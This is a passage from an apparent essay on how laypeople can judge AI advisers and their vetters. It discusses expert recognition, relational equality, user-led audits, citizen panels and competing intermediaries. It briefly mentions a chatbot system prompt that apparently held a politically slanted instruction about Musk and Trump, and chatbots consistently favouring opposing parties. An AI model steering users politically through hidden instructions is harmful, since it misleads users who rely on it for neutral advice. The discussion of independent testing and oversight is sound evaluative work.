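That is far better than the 50 percent the tenant would get by guessing, even though she can't judge either system and often picks the wrong vetter. It is also slightly better than her own test with ten court rulings, which would lead her to the better system about 73 percent of the time if she broke ties with a coin toss.

The result depends on how often bad vetters pick the better system. One who secretly works for the maker of the worse system might do so only 20 percent of the time.

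| Chance of finding a good vetter | Better system, if bad vetters guess | Better system, if bad vetters mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 55% |
| 70% | 78% | 69% |
| 90% | 86% | 83% |

If misleading vetters are common, the tenant would do better to rely on her own test unless she is good at spotting them.

A further layer can help, but less. Suppose a consumer group recommends vetters, and novices are as good at finding a reliable group as they were at finding a good vetter. If reliable groups pick a good vetter 90 percent of the time and other groups do so 50 percent of the time, the novice gets a good vetter 78 percent of the time and the better system 81 percent of the time. At these rates, adding more layers would never raise the chance of getting the better system above about 83 percent. Someone who could already find a good vetter 90 percent of the time would do worse by asking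 such a group.

Choosing a vetter may be the easier task. The tenant can find out who pays a vetter, whether a company can veto its reports and whether it has ever published something its hosts disliked. A vetter's methods may also outlast many versions of a model, so what the tenant learns about the vetter stays useful for longer. But nobody seems to have measured how often novices find a good vetter, and the 70 percent figure is invented.

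Even if that figure were right, she would have only about a 61 percent chance of getting the right answer when her two systems disagree, still assuming that one is right 90 percent of the time and the other 80 percent.

### When experts choose whom to trust

The tenant might trust whichever vetter the others respect most, so that she doesn't have to judge them herself. In *Track Records*, Huang tests this idea with a computer model of a scientific community. Huang calls a community's ability to recognise its most accurate members "meta-expertise".

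The simulated scientists try to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates her beliefs, some more carefully than others. Each also predicts the next toss, and all of them can see how accurate the others' predictions have been. A scientist counts as recognised if many others, especially those who are good at spotting respected colleagues, rank her among the best.

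When the scientists used only their own tosses, recognition soon became a good guide to accuracy. Huang then let them move their beliefs towards those of the colleagues with the best records. This made the community as a whole less accurate, and recognition became a much weaker guide to who was right.

After a few tosses, some scientists have excellent records by chance, and others adopt their mistaken beliefs. Soon everyone believes much the same thing, and no one can tell from the records who is accurate. For example, if the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, a scientist who predicts 70 percent has an expected score of 0.79 per toss on Huang's measure, and one who predicts 72 percent has 0.7896, so it would take an enormous number of tosses to tell them apart.

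The best remedy was to have the scientists wait for 50 tosses before listening to anyone, which greatly improved their accuracy once they began listening. Having half of them choose their sources at random also helped, but less, because those scientists sometimes listened to people with poor records. Huang doubts that either remedy is easy to apply, because waiting can take a lot of resources and each scientist has good reason to want the best sources for herself.

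The model leaves out most of what real experts do, such as explaining their evidence to each other. Huang also describes a similar model, by Bruner and Holman, in which the community does learn whom to trust, partly because its members learn more slowly and see results only from the people they consult. The result is therefore a reason to be cautious about relying on early reputations, not a prediction that experts will fail to recognise each other.

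The warning seems relevant to AI vetting, a young field with a few prominent organisations. METR became independent only in 2023 and has already worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. If newer vetters adopt METR's conclusions because it is well known, their agreement will give the public little extra evidence that those conclusions are correct, and an early mistake could spread. The newer vetters could reduce that danger by recording their own verdicts before they read METR's.

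## Whether vetters form a new rank among citizens

If only people with technical skill can tell good AI advice from bad, novices have to trust them as vetters, and vetters gain an influence over public life that other citizens lack. Patients have long depended on doctors and defendants on lawyers, but each profession's authority was limited to its own field. People ask the same chatbot about their health, their rent and their vote, so whoever decides which chatbot deserves trust can influence all of these decisions. In Convovo's study of the 2026 midterms, Grok and OpenAI's model nearly always picked opposing parties. A vetter who persuaded a million voters to rely on one of them could help decide an election without mentioning politics.

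Vetters could become a new rank without anyone planning it. In *Relational Egalitarianism and Emergent Social Inequalities*, Threet describes how people who share standards can create an informal hierarchy just by praising what they admire, because they may also give more credibility to those they admire. If a vetter wins praise for exposing a dangerous model, people may also take her word on subjects she has never tested.

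One answer is that knowing more doesn't give anyone a right to rule. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from the doctor's expertise. Estlund begins his chapter with John Stuart Mill's remark that the wiser of two people has a claim to greater weight, but that it is difficult to tell which one is wiser, which is the novice–expert problem in politics. Estlund concludes that expertise can't justify political power over people who reasonably doubt who the experts are.

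His argument works against giving vetters extra votes or legal powers. But vetters could have great influence without them, simply because most people follow their recommendations.

### What it means to stand as equals

The worry makes most sense within relational equality, the view that equality is mainly about how people stand towards one another rather than how much each has. Two people can have the same income even though one must obey the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the modern debate partly to a 1999 argument by Elizabeth Anderson, who later proposed criteria for judging scientists. Some supporters of the view care most about respect, while others care most about power and object when it is "unchecked", meaning that the people subject to it can't hold anyone accountable for it or control it democratically.

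Niko Kolodny developed a detailed version in his book *The Pecking Order* (2023). Sharp (2023) explains in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?* that Kolodny thinks people have a claim against being set below others in a hierarchy of power, authority or regard. This claim is separate from their claims to be safe from harm and to have a good life.

Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, distinguishes having power over a person from having more power than she does. A slave owner has power over a slave, while a member of a low caste may have no master, but every member of a higher caste has more power, authority or regard than she does. Vetters are more like members of a higher caste than like masters. A vetter can't make the tenant do anything, but if a million people follow the vetter's advice and nobody follows the tenant's, the vetter has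 far more influence over other citizens than the tenant does.

Philosophers in the republican tradition worry more about masters. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, describes the Roman idea that people with a master are unfree however much latitude the master gives them. By that standard, even a kind and accurate vetter could be objectionable if nobody could escape her control. But the tenant can ignore a vetter's advice. The companies are somewhat more like masters, since they can change or withdraw a system that people depend on, though users can still switch to a rival.

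Whether a ruling class of vetters would be acceptable depends partly on whether hierarchy is bad in itself. Sharp points out that Kolodny treats the claim against inferiority as basic and doesn't say what interest it protects. If hierarchy is bad only because of its effects, such a class might be acceptable as long as everybody got better advice. If Kolodny is right, people would still have a complaint about being made inferior, even if they got better advice.

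### When reliance on experts is compatible with equality

Most reliance on experts makes nobody inferior. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, lists what Kolodny calls "tempering factors", which make a difference in power less objectionable or unobjectionable. A flight attendant can give orders only on the plane, and a teacher only about certain things. A difference in power is also less objectionable if the encounter happens only once, or if the person with less power can leave.

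These factors suggest that dependence on experts becomes a problem when their authority extends to everything, when they answer to nobody, when outsiders can't join them, and when nobody can contest their conclusions. The obvious reply to this worry is that vetting is an ordinary division of labour, like medicine, so the two are worth comparing on each point.

| | Doctors | AI vetters in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
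| Scope | Medicine | Mostly dangerous behaviour and abilities, though the same methods could cover any subject |
| Accountability | Licences, complaints procedures and lawsuits | Mainly reputation and agreements with companies |
| Entry | Long training with published requirements | Anyone can learn the skills, but companies decide who gets inside access |
| Contest | Another doctor can examine the same patient | Another vetter often can't see the same evidence |

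The first row is reassuring for now, because leading vetters such as METR don't rate everyday advice and so have little influence over what the tenant believes about her rent. The other three rows show that vetting still lacks much of what makes medical authority tolerable.

Auditing is a less comforting comparison than medicine, because it shows that an ordinary division of labour can be badly arranged. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also been earning large consulting fees from it. The arrangement improved only after the scandal led the United States to pass a law creating a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. AI vetters seem to have no comparable inspector.

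A division of labour can also make people depend on one another. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) criticises philosophers who rank people by general cognitive ability, with experts at the top. On that view, experts are like Sherlock Holmes, who draws better conclusions than Watson from the same evidence. Vetting doesn't fit this view well, because an engineer who tests chatbots on housing law needs a lawyer to mark the answers and may need tenants to tell her what they would ask. But the dependence is unequal, since a vetter can easily do without any particular tenant.

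### Whether skill or access is the barrier

Ordinary people sometimes lack only the access they need to vet AI systems, though the worry assumes they lack the skill. When xAI let the public read Grok's system prompt, users themselves found the instruction about Musk and Trump. Even skilled researchers outside METR can't check its estimate of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

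Access is only part of the problem. Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks by researchers who had all their own data, yet few of them used statistics to compare models. Opening a company's training records to everyone would help the few people who could interpret them, and the tenant would still depend on those people.

Where people can't vet an AI adviser without special access, much of the power belongs to the companies that grant it. Kolodny's theory suggests a test for such power. Sharp explains that officials are less objectionable as superiors if impersonal reasons justify their office and they have no more discretion than those reasons require. A company may need to protect trade secrets and users' privacy. That could justify some redactions, but it's hard to see how it could justify letting the company choose its own examiners.

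### Faults that users find

Engineers also miss faults that are obvious to the people a system affects. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) describes how users detect and investigate harmful behaviour in systems they use every day, whether or not they understand the underlying programs. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) cites cases in which users of search engines, review sites and translation programs found problems that expert auditors had missed.

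In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping often kept white faces and cut out Black ones. Twitter had tested the program for racial bias before releasing it and had found none. After the complaints, its researchers tested again and measured a difference of about 4 percent in favour of white people. The company then began to show photographs uncropped. Users found the fault, but a systematic test was needed to show that it was real and much smaller than the most striking examples suggested.

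Members of a group can also correct engineers about what counts as a fault. *ModelCitizens* (2025), a collection of judgments about toxic language, includes a comment about Asian people that Asian readers considered harmless. Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's moderation program both classified it as toxic, so an engineer who checked one program against the other would have found that they agreed.

Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026), in *MonitrLLM*, built a browser extension that lets a community collect such evidence systematically. Users describe a ChatGPT conversation, say what they wanted from it and how it went, rate their satisfaction and attach a link to the transcript. In a two-week pilot, 26 students submitted 206 reports. Their average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, but they failed to achieve their goal in 23.1 percent of cases, so satisfaction scores alone would have hidden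 many failures. Conversations with several exchanges failed 2.5 times as often as those with only one, perhaps because people keep asking when the first answer doesn't help.

The students chose which conversations to report, so 23.1 percent isn't ChatGPT's failure rate. A bigger limitation for novices is that the researchers counted a failure only if the student's comments or rating indicated one. If a tenant had happily accepted wrong legal advice, the conversation would have counted as a success. User reports can therefore reveal useless or confusing answers, but not mistakes that no user noticed.

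### Evaluations that communities help to write

Communities can contribute before a test begins by deciding what it should measure. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes a health benchmark in India. The researchers interviewed five civil-society organisations about what people ask and what a good answer needs. Fifteen paid workers, all native speakers of Hindi, Kannada or Malayalam, then wrote questions from their own lives and marked three models' answers. Their questions reflected things that translated medical exams leave out, such as stigma, family pressure and a shortage of local clinics.

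AI models marked the same answers, and their scores were very consistent but fell within a narrow range. The workers' scores varied more and were more sensitive to wording, completeness and subtle factual differences, though some of the extra variation may have been noise. The researchers had recruited the workers for their knowledge of language and culture, but the workers also marked accuracy, and those marks have much the same weakness as any novice's. The workers also could not speak for everyone in their communities, since they were all under 40 and regular chatbot users, and 14 of the 15 had studied beyond high school.

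*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) had communities help write the criteria for judging pictures of their own cultural objects. A community may prefer some accurate pictures over others to represent it, and engineers cannot make that choice for it. Because the work took participants considerable time, the researchers suggest that communities could instead revise criteria drafted by an AI model, though a group that starts from a draft may overlook whatever the draft omits.

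Other AI tools could also make vetting easier. The tenant could ask a model to write a program that tests both of her systems on twenty court rulings and tabulates the results, which would spare her much of the technical work. She would still need to know how the courts had ruled. If she let an AI model mark the answers, she would have to trust that model instead. AI tools therefore reduce her dependence on programmers more than on people who know the law.

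A tenants' association could combine these methods. Its members would supply realistic questions, including some about awkward cases such as lodgers and people with no written agreement. A housing lawyer and someone with testing experience would do the rest of the work, and the members could see why the questions mattered.

### Rival vetters, citizen panels and rights to test

Having several vetters limits the power of each. Suppose a million people follow one vetter, who recommends the worse of two systems 10 percent of the time. Now suppose five vetters have 200,000 followers each and are wrong just as often, but independently.

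| | One vetter | Five independent vetters |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of people who get the wrong recommendation | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance that all million get it | 10% | 0.001% |
| Chance that the vetters disagree, so people can see that someone is wrong | None | 41% |

The average follower does no better with five vetters than with one unless she compares their recommendations. But with five, it is very unlikely that everyone makes the same mistake, and no single vetter can steer the whole electorate. Much of this benefit disappears if the vetters copy one another, as it does when AI systems share errors.

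Rivals can contest a vetter's conclusions more easily when she publishes her methods. Chandna and colleagues found bugs in an influential experiment by examining its code. Arena has adopted a few of the reforms that Singh and colleagues proposed. Publication kept technical specialists from presenting a single view, but it didn't bring laypeople into the argument, since the critics in both cases were technical specialists too.

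Citizen panels bring in laypeople, usually chosen by lot, who are given time to question experts and then asked for a recommendation. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) cites Jack Stilgoe's argument in *Science* that such assemblies could help with AI's "democracy problem". Sharp thinks Kolodny is too quick to dismiss selection by lot and rotation in office. Vetters could be rotated too. If a company had to change its examiners every few years, it would have less chance to grow close to them.

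In 2019 researchers in England asked two citizens' juries of 18 people each whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or able to explain its decisions. For medical decisions, such as diagnosing a stroke, the jurors mostly preferred accuracy. For hiring and criminal justice, they gave explanations more weight. They didn't need to understand AI systems to answer, because the question was what people should be able to demand from them.

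A panel could similarly decide how an AI legal adviser should balance wrong answers against refusals, because technical facts can't determine how many refusals are acceptable to prevent one eviction. A panel would be much less useful for judging whether a particular answer about rent is correct. It would also depend on whoever chose its expert witnesses.

Estlund explains why equality alone can't be the goal. Deciding a political question by coin toss would treat everyone equally, since no one would have any influence, but nobody would accept it as a substitute for voting because people also want a procedure that tends to get things right. Picking an AI adviser at random would likewise create no superior rank, but it would waste whatever the vetters know.

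Outsiders need permission as well as ability to test. States United and Which? tested publicly available products, and a tenants' association could do the same. But in 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that companies' terms of use discourage deeper testing, because a researcher who probes a model for faults risks losing her account or facing legal action. They asked companies to promise not to punish research done in good faith. The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further for very large online platforms by letting researchers request data that isn't public. But those researchers must belong to a research organisation and get a regulator's approval, so the right mostly enlarges the group of vetters and is little help to a tenants' association.

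### Human intermediaries that contest one another

*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues for spreading authority much more widely. It is about using AI to detect and suppress misinformation, but its reasoning also bears on who should vet AI advice. It compares a centralised approach, in which AI decides what people may say or see, with a decentralised one, in which journalists, podcasters, civic groups and other "knowledge intermediaries" challenge each other in public.

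The case against the centralised approach is that its reliability is hard to check. To know that a program has correctly labelled a claim as misinformation, its designers need to know that the program is reliable, which requires them to know already which claims are misinformation. They could appeal to expert consensus, but then they would have to decide which consensus to follow, and scientific facts certain enough to be safe from revision settle few political disputes.

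Completely free debate isn't enough either, because a persuasive minority can convince the majority of a falsehood, and a majority can use debate to find better excuses for its errors. Training every citizen to spot misinformation would ask too much of people. The proposed solution is to rely on intermediaries who specialise in explaining research to particular groups. Experts can make a study trustworthy to other experts by judging whether its data are sound. An intermediary who knows a group's circumstances and fears can make the finding trustworthy to that group as well. Citizens would then compare what intermediaries tell them with what they learn from discussion among themselves, and revise their trust in each. AI would be one more source, with no power to overrule the others.

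The tenant already has intermediaries of this kind. A tenants' union, a landlords' association and a local newspaper could each publish tests of AI legal advice and criticise the others' tests. If the landlords' association found that a system wrongly told tenants to withhold rent, the union would have good reason to look for mistakes in that test. The tenant could learn from the argument without fully trusting either side or giving anyone general authority over what she believes.

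The paper itself raises the "symmetry problem" that bad intermediaries can copy whatever good ones do to win trust. A charlatan can know his audience, tell good stories and answer criticism. The paper accepts that there is usually no reliable way to tell the two apart, and says that pretending to have one would be worse. But a citizen who can't tell them apart faces the novice–expert problem again.

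Public contest doesn't always favour the truth. Khan and colleagues found that lying became easier when the judge couldn't check quotations, and many political claims are at least that hard to check. The paper defends several key steps only as "plausible to presume", including the claim that specialisation tends to produce good intermediaries. It offers no measurements showing that decentralised systems lead to fewer false beliefs. It argues that designers can't easily know that a centralised system works, but the same is true of a decentralised one.

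Intermediaries could also lose the independence that makes them useful. If the union, the landlords' association and the newspaper all used the same chatbot to prepare their tests, they might repeat its errors while appearing to check one another. Some intermediaries could also be much richer than others, so that landlords had a well-staffed testing programme and tenants had one volunteer. Kolodny would remedy unequal power over shared institutions by giving people equal influence over them. For vetting, that might mean publicly funding groups that can't afford to run their own tests and requiring them to publish the questions, answers and marking.
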